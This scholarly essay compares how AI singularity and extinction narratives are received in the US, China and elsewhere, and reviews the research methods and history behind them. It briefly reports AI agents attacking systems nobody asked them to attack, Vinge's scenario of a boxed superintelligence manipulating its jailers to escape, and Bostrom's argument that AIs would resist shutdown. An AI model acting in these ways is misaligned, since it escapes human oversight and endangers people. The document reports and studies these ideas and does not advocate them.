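# How AI apocalypse and singularity narratives are received in different countries and cultures

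## The stories being compared and the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary

Singularity and AI apocalypse narratives describe a future in which machines surpass human intelligence and life as people know it ends. In the hopeful version, the machines cure disease and end scarcity, perhaps even death. In the fearful version, they kill everyone or leave humanity with no say in its future. Writers in the United States and Britain largely shaped the current form of both versions. Governments, philosophers, churches and film-makers in other countries have since adopted, rewritten or rejected them.

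On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to build its own successors, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, publicly agreed with him, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. On Monday, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry for comment. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*).

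The disagreement between the two countries about whether AI is dangerous is less clear-cut than it first appears, and explaining why requires some terms.

### One plot, two endings

The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. The usual mechanism is an *intelligence explosion*, the hypothesis that a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid improvement, because each generation would build a more capable one faster than the last. AI companies now call this recursive self-improvement. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from I. J. Good in the 1960s through Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil to Nick Bostrom. The end product would be a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

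*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Each of these terms can apply without the others, though people often use them together. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Control failed without any superintelligence, and nobody was hurt. He also lists bioterrorism as a separate danger from losing control, since a perfectly obedient AI could help a person make a weapon. A government can therefore act on one of these worries without acting on the others.

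The hopeful and fearful stories both begin with machines surpassing human beings and a break in ordinary history, followed by either salvation or extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare two manifestos, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction, and one from the investor Marc Andreessen. MIRI expects a superintelligence with its own goals to disempower humanity and wipe it out, either on purpose or as a side effect. Andreessen expects intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until scarcity ends. Neither manifesto fits this pattern exactly. Andreessen expects abundance to arrive more by steady increments than by a sudden break, and MIRI's story has two possible endings, because it allows that a superintelligence with the right goals could do enormous good.

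A single text can contain both endings. Amodei's essay describes AI curing most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and, a few paragraphs later, a swarm of agents that might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. In an earlier essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted, he complained that the doom talk of 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In the same essay he called the present "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", a metaphor that also has some religious overtones.

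An *apocalyptic* narrative, in the strict religious sense, is one in which the present world ends and a better one replaces it, though newspapers use the word more loosely. A story of the end alone is *eschatological*. By these definitions, the singularity story is apocalyptic, but the story of extinction by AI is only eschatological. The vision of a better world usually comes from *transhumanism*, the view that technology can and should help people overcome their biological limits, including death.

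The third text that Oldenburg and Papyshev read is by the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers neither fear a superintelligence nor look forward to one. They want the communities that AI harms today to be able to refuse it. Since a group within the American debate can reject both the apocalypse and singularity stories, a rejection in Delhi or Nairobi is not by itself evidence of anything peculiar to Indian or Kenyan culture.

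Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three groups treat the course of the technology as predetermined. That seems too strong for MIRI, which asks governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development. There would be little point in asking if MIRI thought nobody could change that course. The comparison is also based on one text per group.

### What makes a vision an imaginary

Stories cross borders easily, but how institutions respond to them varies more. Scholars of science and technology explain this variation with the concept of the *sociotechnical imaginary*. Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced it in *Containing the Atom* to explain why the United States and South Korea had treated nuclear power so differently. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", while the dominant idea in South Korea was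 "atoms for development". These ideas shaped how each country responded to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

The definition of a sociotechnical imaginary has two versions. In 2009, Jasanoff and Kim wrote of "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show up in the design and completion of "nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects" (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Negotiating the future of AI*). They tied the concept closely to the state's power to pick development priorities, hand out money and build infrastructure. An imaginary in this sense describes an attainable future and also prescribes one that the government thinks people should reach.

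In the 2015 edited book *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff defines sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She adds that shared ideas of social life and social order inspire these visions, and that people expect advances in science and technology both to bring about that order and to be supported by it.

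The new definition no longer mentions the nation, so a company, a social movement or a profession can also have an imaginary. It requires institutions to keep the vision stable and people to act it out in public, so a mere hope doesn't qualify. But Matthew Paskins, in his 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, noted that most of the chapters still went country by country. The wider definition is more useful for AI, because so much of the story comes from companies and their employees.

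The word "desirable" in the definition of an imaginary fits poorly with a story of extinction. But Richter and her co-authors write that states and other powerful groups commit resources either to realise a possible future or to prevent it. The American nuclear case already included a feared future, since containment only makes sense if something might escape. A feared future can therefore belong to an imaginary when it justifies a wanted one, such as powerful AI under reliable human control, while a warning of extinction with no programme attached is only a narrative.

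A *narrative* is a story people tell, while an *imaginary* also includes the money, rules and laboratories behind it. Richter cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who compared AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany and found the narratives remarkably similar but the imaginaries strikingly different. Ministers in all four countries could say that AI is a revolution every country must join, and then fund quite different things. This is a good reason not to judge a country's reception of the singularity by its speeches alone.

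An *ideology* is a general set of beliefs about how people should run a society, and it need not mention technology. Andreessen's vision of the abundance he expects AI to create draws on an ideology, his faith in markets. The line between an ideology and a vision like this is not sharp. Paskins complains that Jasanoff and Kim never settle whether imaginaries work at the level of what a whole society takes for granted, as secularism did when it changed what everyone, including religious people, could imagine.

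A *policy* is easier to distinguish from an imaginary, because it has a stated goal and somebody to hold responsible. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less goal-directed and less politically accountable than policy agendas. For example, a ban on exporting advanced chips is a policy, while the vision of national leadership in AI that made the ban seem sensible belongs to an imaginary.

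*Vanguard vision* is Hilgartner's term for a future that a small elite group holds but the wider society has not taken up. It may become an imaginary, but Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), who reviewed 306 articles that used Jasanoff and Kim's concept in *Shaping the future*, found that this does not happen automatically. In one of their examples, from Sweden, technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers but never caught on more widely.

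It is debatable whether the fearful AI story is still a vanguard vision. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". That is far more than a small group. But the signatories were asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing down that don't exist yet.

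### How an imaginary travels

Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary: origin, embedding, resistance and extension. The phases overlap, and a vision can fail during any of them.

An imaginary often begins with one person or a small elite. A chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* follows Cecil Rhodes, who at 24 dreamed of bringing much of the world under British rule. TORCH's *Dreaming Ideas into the World* retells the case as the start of a century of racially segregated industry in southern Africa. Rhodes's private idea became a collective one because he and others built it into mines, farms and the physical separation of people. This phase is called embedding, when a vision becomes part of objects and institutions that outlast the enthusiasm of the person who first had it. Companies can do this too. IBM and Cisco promoted the "smart city" with a story about technology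 rescuing cities from crisis.

People can resist through criticism or protest, and they often offer a rival vision. Hendriks and colleagues describe a conflict over coal in which one side imagined secure domestic energy and economic development, while the other imagined a fair and democratic move away from coal.

Extension, the spread of an imaginary to a new place, matters most for an international comparison. Hendriks and colleagues insist that extension is never plain copying. After the Second World War, Austrians reworked the nuclear imaginaries they had received from abroad to suit a country that now saw itself as peaceful and neutral. In another of their examples, three countries imported the innovation model of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Britain interpreted it as a local cluster around Cambridge University, Portugal as a nationwide network for catching up, and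 Singapore as a global alliance that would let a city-state overcome the limits of its small size. If this pattern holds for AI, countries will probably make some local changes to the American story, and a country that adopts it unchanged would need explaining.

Paskins finds Jasanoff and her contributors strikingly uninterested in how visions reach people, through films, newspapers, songs or going to church. This weakness in the concept matters for AI because a film about murderous robots can spread to other countries without government help, and research that focuses mainly on institutions will tend to miss it.

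### Sorting the cases

Four questions make the stories comparable. What does the speaker expect to happen? When? Whom does it threaten or save? And who should act?

The answers make it fairly mechanical to sort statements. Each statement belongs to a particular speaker at a particular time, never to a whole country. The first check is whether the speaker accepts the core of the story, that machines may exceed human abilities or escape human control.

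- *Resistance*: the speaker addresses the core and rejects it, as false, as foreign or as a cover for somebody's interests.
- *Adoption*: the speaker accepts the core and gives the same answers to all four questions as the original story. Translation and local examples do not count as changes.
- *Adaptation*: the speaker accepts the core but replaces at least one of the answers. Someone who believes in the danger and distrusts the Americans who warn of it belongs here, because the quarrel is over who should act.

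In the September 2026 exchange, the Reuters question combined the call for a slowdown with Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Guo's Monday answer looks like resistance when read alone, but he didn't say which of the two he was answering. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, took him to be dismissing the slowdown. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, a post for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, described the question as being about American companies calling China's AI a threat. The Chinese phrase behind "fear-mongering" in their post literally means spreading all kinds of "threat narratives", which fits Zhu and Wang's reading better.

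On Tuesday Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify. Guo now wanted countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. He added that no single country or company could find the solution alone, as reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

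| | Amodei, 12 September | Guo, 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| What does he expect? | Self-improving AI may outrun human control | AI may get out of control; people may also misuse it |
| When? | Possibly a swarm able to seize the internet in 6–12 months | No date, though AI is developing at "incredible speed" |
| Whom does it threaten or save? | Humanity at large, through catastrophe or through cures and abundance | No particular victims; the benefits should go to everyone |
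| Who should act? | AI companies, democracies together, and authoritarian governments as far as possible | All countries, with the United Nations as the main channel |

By the rule above, Tuesday's statement is an adaptation because it keeps the danger, drops the date, and gives the United Nations the role that Amodei gave to companies and democracies. This classification is slightly uncertain because Guo did not say whether "out of control" meant machines acting on their own or people using them without restraint. Bloomberg had mentioned biological weapons in its question, which suggests the second.

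Silence about a story should not count as rejecting it. Guo said nothing about loss of control in Monday's answer, and anyone who had counted him as resisting that story would have had to retract the classification within 24 hours. Officials may leave a story out because they are answering the other half of a question, using different words for the same worry, or working under a censor. Some have never had to think about the matter. Speakers who have not addressed a story therefore stay unclassified until they do.

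## How researchers study shared visions of AI

When researchers sort statements about AI by country, the sources they choose largely determine whose vision they find. Newspapers carry what editors choose to print. A national AI strategy gives the government's view, an interview gives an expert's, and a manifesto gives a committed campaigner's.

### Counting themes in newspapers

In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang examined whether a country's economy, politics and culture affect how its press writes about AI, and whether the coverage changes over time. They analysed coverage from 2011 to 2022 in nine newspapers from the UK, China and India using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together.

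In the most common version of the method, the program ignores word order and treats each article as a mixture of topics. A topic is just a list of words with a probability attached to each one. The chance that a word picked at random from an article is, say, "worker" is then:

P(word | article) = sum over all topics of P(word | topic) × P(topic | article)

Suppose an article is 70% about jobs and 30% about computer chips, and "worker" makes up 4% of the words in the jobs topic and 0.1% in the chips topic. The chance that any given word in the article is "worker" is then 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 2.8%. The program starts with only the words. It estimates the share of each topic in each article and the probability of each word in each topic, adjusting both until they fit the articles as well as possible. The researcher usually decides how many topics to look for, then names each one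 after reading its most typical words.

Wang and colleagues found both utopian and dystopian narratives about AI, like those earlier technologies attracted, and concluded that countries project their existing priorities, hopes and fears onto it. Topic modelling suits a broad conclusion like this because it can cover more news than a team could read, but it is much worse at showing what a writer thinks of an idea. An article that predicts the singularity and one that ridicules it use many of the same words, so they may well be grouped under the same topic, although one shows adoption of the idea and the other resistance to it. Articles that express fear of extinction can also be grouped under another subject. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that all compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts, and a program could easily file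 such articles under arms control or the environment.

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (2025) added the United States and combined topic modelling with content analysis, in which researchers check each article against a fixed list of themes. The list came from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), for which Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted the visions in these works into four hopes, each linked to a matching fear by the question of control.

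| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

The 2025 study found that British and American newspapers were more dystopian, while Chinese and Indian ones were more utopian. But of the four fears in the study's scheme, only uprising closely matches the story of AI wiping out humanity, and the British and American papers worried mainly about job losses and misinformation. A newspaper could therefore be dystopian about AI without mentioning extinction. The scheme also fits some of the material badly. Misinformation has no obvious place among the four fears. Technological leadership, a common theme in China and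 India, presumably counts as dominance, which is a hope for the leading country and possibly a fear for its neighbours.

The gloom in AI news may also have little to do with AI itself. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles that the same search had returned but that were mainly about other topics. They then used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state each story's moral in one sentence, reduce it to two or three keywords, and rate the article as negative, neutral or positive. Human readers checked 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, although the two models' keyword rankings agreed only weakly to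 moderately.

North American stories about AI focused more on risk, greed and exploitation, and less on progress and cooperation, than stories elsewhere. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But North American papers were less negative about AI than about other things, as 41% of their comparison articles were negative.

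When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the tone of each article, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The adjustment probably removes too much of the lead, since an article may count as negative because it warns about AI. The comparison articles are better evidence, and they suggest that much of the difference between regions comes from differences in journalism.

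A study's choice of categories can also make a narrative hard to measure. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted coverage in six countries by type of risk. One type combined over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human agency, and it averaged 8.3% of each country's coverage. Readers cannot tell from that figure how often the news outlets wrote about machines taking over.

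### Reading national AI strategies

Governments can do more than newspapers to realize a vision of AI because they can fund it. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) studhies 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, from 2017 to 2021. Bareis and Katzenbach chose texts that a government had officially labelled as AI strategy and that contained some policy measures. The set includes China's 2017 development plan, the summary of a White House summit and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

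The researchers first read every document closely, regardless of country, and noted the recurring themes. They then grouped these themes into a few building blocks and worked out how the blocks fitted together into one argument.

All four countries presented AI as unstoppable, whether as a complete break with history or as the latest in a line of great industrial revolutions. They argued that other countries were already moving, so falling behind would endanger the economy and even the social order. A German strategy paper warns that in this phase "the fast beat the slow". They concluded that leaders must step in because nobody knows exactly how things will turn out. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this conclusion is in tension with the claim that AI is unstoppable, since an unstoppable force leaves leaders little to decide.

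What the leaders then proposed to do differed a great deal:

- Germany concentrated on manufacturing and tied AI to self-determination and social participation.
- France promised AI for humanity, including better medicine and zero-emission transport.
- The Trump administration wanted to clear regulation out of the way of American industry and workers.
- China planned systems that would forecast social problems, give early warning of them and keep society stable.

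The shared opening sounds much like a singularity narrative, because it describes a break after which little will be the same. But the futures that follow are about market share, hospitals or public order, and don't depend on AI surpassing humans.

Close reading can show how the parts of an argument fit together and where they contradict each other, which topic modelling can't, but another reader might group the themes differently. The type of document may also explain some of the contrast between French humanism and Chinese social control, since a president's speech at the Collège de France, one of France's most prestigious academic institutions, will naturally sound more philosophical than a government development plan.

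### Interviewing the people involved

Strategy documents state the agreed position and omit the disagreements behind it. To study those disagreements, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 experts for *Negotiating AI(s) futures*: 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They recruited the experts through direct messages, personal networks and recommendations from earlier interviewees.

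Richter and colleagues coded each interview for six things: who holds a vision, what kind of AI it concerns, what the vision is, how desirable it is, where and when it is set, and what it might lead to. The coding follows a framework that Brause, Schäfer, Katzenbach and colleagues illustrated with American news coverage in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication*. Richter and colleagues then compared the interviews within and across countries and identified three dominant imaginaries for each country.

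Germany, the United States and China each had a version of the "AI race", and people in all three feared that their own country would be left behind. Germans hoped to keep their economic position and digital sovereignty through well-regulated innovation, while the American version was about global dominance. Chinese interviewees described their country as something like a stumbling superpower, proud of its ambitions but dependent on foreign chips and on a system of state support that favoured large companies.

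None of the nine imaginaries describes a singularity or human extinction. The closest is a rejection of both by many interviewees in Germany and the United States, who insisted that AI is only a tool and complained about utopian and dystopian extremes. One American compared it to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. Academics and campaign groups held this view in both countries, while American government and industry preferred to talk about the AI race. American academics may therefore be closer to German academics than to American lobbyists on this question.

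The Chinese interviewees are harder to classify. They described AI as a trustworthy solution to inequality, ageing and crime, but also criticised a restless tech culture that chases quick profits. The interview guide covered the general outlook for AI but had no heading for superintelligence, so interviewees who didn't mention it may still have had an opinion about it.

Interviews are useful for learning what people would not put in an official document. American interviewees said that their companies advertise "AI" to the public but talk about specific model functions in-house, and some Chinese interviewees called their country's efforts at AI ethics largely cosmetic. Interviews cannot show how common such views are. Seven of the ten people interviewed in China were academics and three worked in industry. Journalists there declined to be interviewed, and the researchers found few independent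 groups working on AI. The study's breakdown of its 40 interviews lists nobody under government in any of the three countries, so its account of governments' visions comes mostly from other people's descriptions.

### Taking manifestos apart

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute because each was prominent in its camp and had published something like a manifesto. They compared the three texts using the same four groups of questions: what future society will look like, who wins and who loses, whether AI continues the history of technology or breaks with it, and whether people can still change its course.

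Asking who wins and who loses brings out differences between these visions. According to MIRI, even a government or laboratory that controlled a superintelligence would gain only a short-term advantage, and if the system had the wrong goals, everyone would lose. Andreessen presents entrepreneurs who build things as the winners and regulators as obstacles, though he expects markets to spread the benefits to everyone. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants the communities that research affects to help design it and be paid for their work.

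This is the most useful of the four methods for telling adoption from adaptation, because it separates a story into parts and makes it easy to see which part a later speaker has replaced. It doesn't measure how many people believe the story. Manifestos are meant to rally supporters, so they also tend to make camps look further apart than they are. A country where nobody has published a manifesto would be left out of the comparison.

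### The Global AI Narratives project

Cave and Dihal also worked on a project to find stories from places that earlier research had neglected. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of its funders, complained that the United States and Europe dominated academic and policy discussion of AI. The project built on a 2017 initiative by the Royal Society and Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

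For its *Global AI Narratives* project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence planned ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America. Each would share its findings with the others and with British and North American partners. The project ran from 2018 to 2022, a year longer than planned, and led to *Imagining AI*, a collection that Cave and Dihal edited for Oxford University Press. The Centre discloses that the project was funded by the Templeton foundation, the Leverhulme Trust and DeepMind Ethics & Society, which belonged to an AI company and is now part of Google DeepMind.

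Workshops like these can turn up novels, films and religious ideas that a keyword search in English would miss, but they can't show how many people know of them or take them seriously. The project's description also starts from the claim that different religious, literary and philosophical traditions have led to different ideas about intelligent machines, which may be true but is one of the things the research should test. An expert invited to speak about a region has good reason to emphasize what is distinctive there and leave out what it shares with other places, such as California.

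An AI company and two charitable foundations funded the work. The company has an interest in how the public sees AI, so it is fair to ask whether its money influenced the research. But the work hardly reads like advertising, since Cave and Dihal's list of visions gives a machine uprising the same weight as immortality.

### Problems the methods share

Relying on English-language news can bias a study. A Chinese news organisation that publishes in English writes largely for foreigners, and India's English-language press leaves out most Indian readers. One remedy is to use more languages. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covered 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages and found a strong emphasis on education, professional roles and governance. However, it relied on metadata, so it could have replaced the bias towards English with errors from automatic tagging.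 Piper and Pearman addressed the problem better by comparing articles about AI with other articles from the same English-language sources, which should cancel out at least some of those sources' peculiarities.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarises a 2024 study by Van Noort that found national pride and optimism in Chinese state-aligned media and almost nothing about risk. A press under political control is poor evidence of what readers, or even its own journalists, privately think, but it is quite good evidence of the official vision of AI, which is public by definition. It is a mistake to label the result "China", because it describes the Chinese state.

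*Translation.* Bareis and Katzenbach emphasize the Chinese plan's aim to raise the "intelligentization" of the whole society. The English word sounds strange and rather menacing, but the usual Chinese term, *zhinenghua*, is an everyday word that advertisers also use for household appliances. The plan does propose monitoring people, but the English vocabulary makes the proposals sound more exotic than they would to a Chinese reader. Richter and colleagues handle this better by printing key phrases in Chinese next to the English, so that others can check them. Studying a single country, as Duff does with Chinese media, leaves more room for this kind of care.

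Nine newspapers are a small sample for comparing three countries, and the choice of papers could produce the result. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Nguyen and Hekman found that left-leaning newspapers wrote more about fairness and inequality, while centre-right ones favoured competitiveness and national leadership. This resembles the contrast between Britain and America on one side and China and India on the other, so differences that appear national may reflect the papers' politics. The best argument for comparing nations is that states pass the laws and provide much of the funding. That argument works well for official strategies but less well for newspapers or films.

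Editors, ministers, experts and manifesto writers are not typical of the public, so some studies look at other groups. *Minding the gap(s)* (Sartori and Bocca, 2023) examined awareness, knowledge and emotional responses to AI within the University of Bologna, and compared people by gender, generation and competence. A university is still a fairly narrow sample. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of AI and Its Associated Factors* (Fan, Lee and Siu) used a deliberative poll in several countries, in which members of the public learned about the issue and discussed it before answering. This method gives people a chance to form a view on something unfamiliar, but it also leaves them better informed than the rest of the public. Opinion surveys reach more people, but in less depth than fieldwork such as Robert Geraci's in India.

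It is harder still to show that an imaginary caused a policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories like the three they studied are turning into policy. For example, they connect the British AI Security Institute's work on catastrophic risks with the fear of extinction. But they admit that they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. A law may also resemble a story because both have another cause, such as fear of losing a market.

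Bareis and Katzenbach make the stronger claim that promises and spending can lock a government into the future it has described. Later American policy supports this only in part. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that triggered regulation when training a model took more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2025 Donald Trump issued an order to remove barriers to AI development. American leadership in AI remained the goal under both presidents, but the approach to regulation changed sharply.

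Scholars of imaginaries can reply that visions and policies shape each other, so nobody should expect causation to run in only one direction. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. Cases with detailed records would provide a more convincing answer. Bakiner, whose work Oldenburg and Papyshev describe, analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that companies, campaigners and other groups imagined AI and the role of law quite differently. A researcher could compare those responses with the final text to see whose ideas were kept, then ask the people who drafted the law why they kept them.

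## The United States: where the singularity and extinction stories took shape

The American story has a detailed record. The main writers behind it, the earliest of whom were British, wrote down what they expected and roughly when. Two of them later explained why they had changed their minds.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing already expected machines to take control in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

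1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

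The definition almost directly implies that such a machine could design a better one. It doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, although Good thought one would unquestionably follow. Even a machine that outdid every engineer alive could find each improvement harder to make than the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called MIRI, later tried to define this gap precisely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much further improvement each improvement would make possible, and called the answer *k*. In a simplified version, suppose the first gain is one unit and each gain leads to another *k* times as large. If *k* is one half, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If *k* is 1.5, the tenth gain is about 38 times the first.

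Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds. If *k* is below 1, AI fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, whose doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is far above 1, a single system rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computers, and becomes vastly more intelligent before anyone can react.

Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If *k* had been that high without counting the few neutrons that emerge late, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi had calculated this beforehand, so he could shut the reaction down in time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same calculation for AI.

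Yudkowsky leans towards an intelligence explosion. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each big gain in the intelligence of human ancestors, but he admits that his short version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Human evolution is also a single example, and natural selection is a very different process from engineering.

Good wanted people to build the machine soon, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on it. The film-maker James Barrat interviewed Good's friends for a book, and an extract appeared as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat connects Good's hope to the Cold War and to Good's wartime work, when early computers helped save Britain. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did.

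### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made "the Singularity" the name for this event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

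Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could lock it up. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would surely have time to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to an escape. Vinge thought building strict rules into the machine would not help much either, because the rules would make it less capable and a competitor would build one without them.

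Vinge believed that no government could prevent the Singularity, even if every government feared it, because any country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else finished first. He considered human extinction one possible result and suspected that there were worse ones, suggesting that readers think about how people treat animals. But he thought people could still influence how the process began.

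Other writers were more cheerful. In *After Life* (1989), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to estimate when computers would match the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which sends the brain about a million signals, each updated ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each update, which comes to a billion instructions per second. Moravec guessed that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much work, equivalent to 10 trillion instructions per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

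Supercomputers reached that speed early, in about 2000, but the cheap general-purpose robots that Moravec expected by the same year did not arrive. The calculation also covers only speed, and he relied on robotics research to supply the software.

Moravec complained that people might spend their extended lives "staring stupidly" at machines that described their own discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would be a poor way to keep up, since improved humans would still be made of protein and slow neurons. He preferred to move the mind into a machine.

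The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this hope to a much larger audience with *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The book topped Amazon's science bestseller list, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*. Kurzweil expected the Singularity in about 2045. He thought people would merge with their technology and live as long as they wanted, and that intelligence would eventually spread through the universe.

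Unlike Good, Kurzweil begins with technology as a whole, which he thinks doubles its rate of progress every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. His forecast includes self-improving machines, but it depends on that trend continuing for decades, whereas Good's depends on what happens after one particular invention. Evidence against one forecast therefore need not weaken the other.

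### How hope turned into warning

In 1998, when Good was 82, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person for an award ceremony. In it, he recalled his claim that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine and suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction". He now thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings." Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, but Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant.

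Yudkowsky changed his mind much younger. In the late 1990s he wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By 2001 he was asking how to make an AI benevolent, the subject of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that until late 2002 he had never really believed the project could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people but doesn't bother with a seat belt. Looking back at his early designs, he concluded that they would have been lethal if they had worked at all, and that he had to stop.

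Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave the warning its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument rests mainly on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine need not have goals that people would consider sensible or kind. The second is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) retells Bostrom's famous example of a machine given the harmless-looking task of making paperclips, which uses up the Earth's resources, including people, to make more of them.

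The fear was therefore there from the start, in Turing's remark and in Good's proviso about docility. But control took up half a sentence in Good's famous paragraph, and by 2014 it was the main subject of a book. These are the versions against which later adoption or adaptation can be judged:

| | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does he expect? | An intelligence explosion | Superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era | A merger of people and machines | A superintelligence that may have the wrong goals |
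| When? | Probably before 2000 | 2005–2030 | About 2045 | No fixed date |
| Whom does it threaten or save? | It saves humanity, if the machine is docile | It may kill people or reduce them to something like animals | It frees people from ageing and bodily limits | It threatens everyone, though success would bring huge benefits |
| Who should act? | Scientists, by building it soon | Its creators, who can shape only the beginning | Inventors, though he expects the trend to continue anyway | Researchers, by solving the problem of control first |

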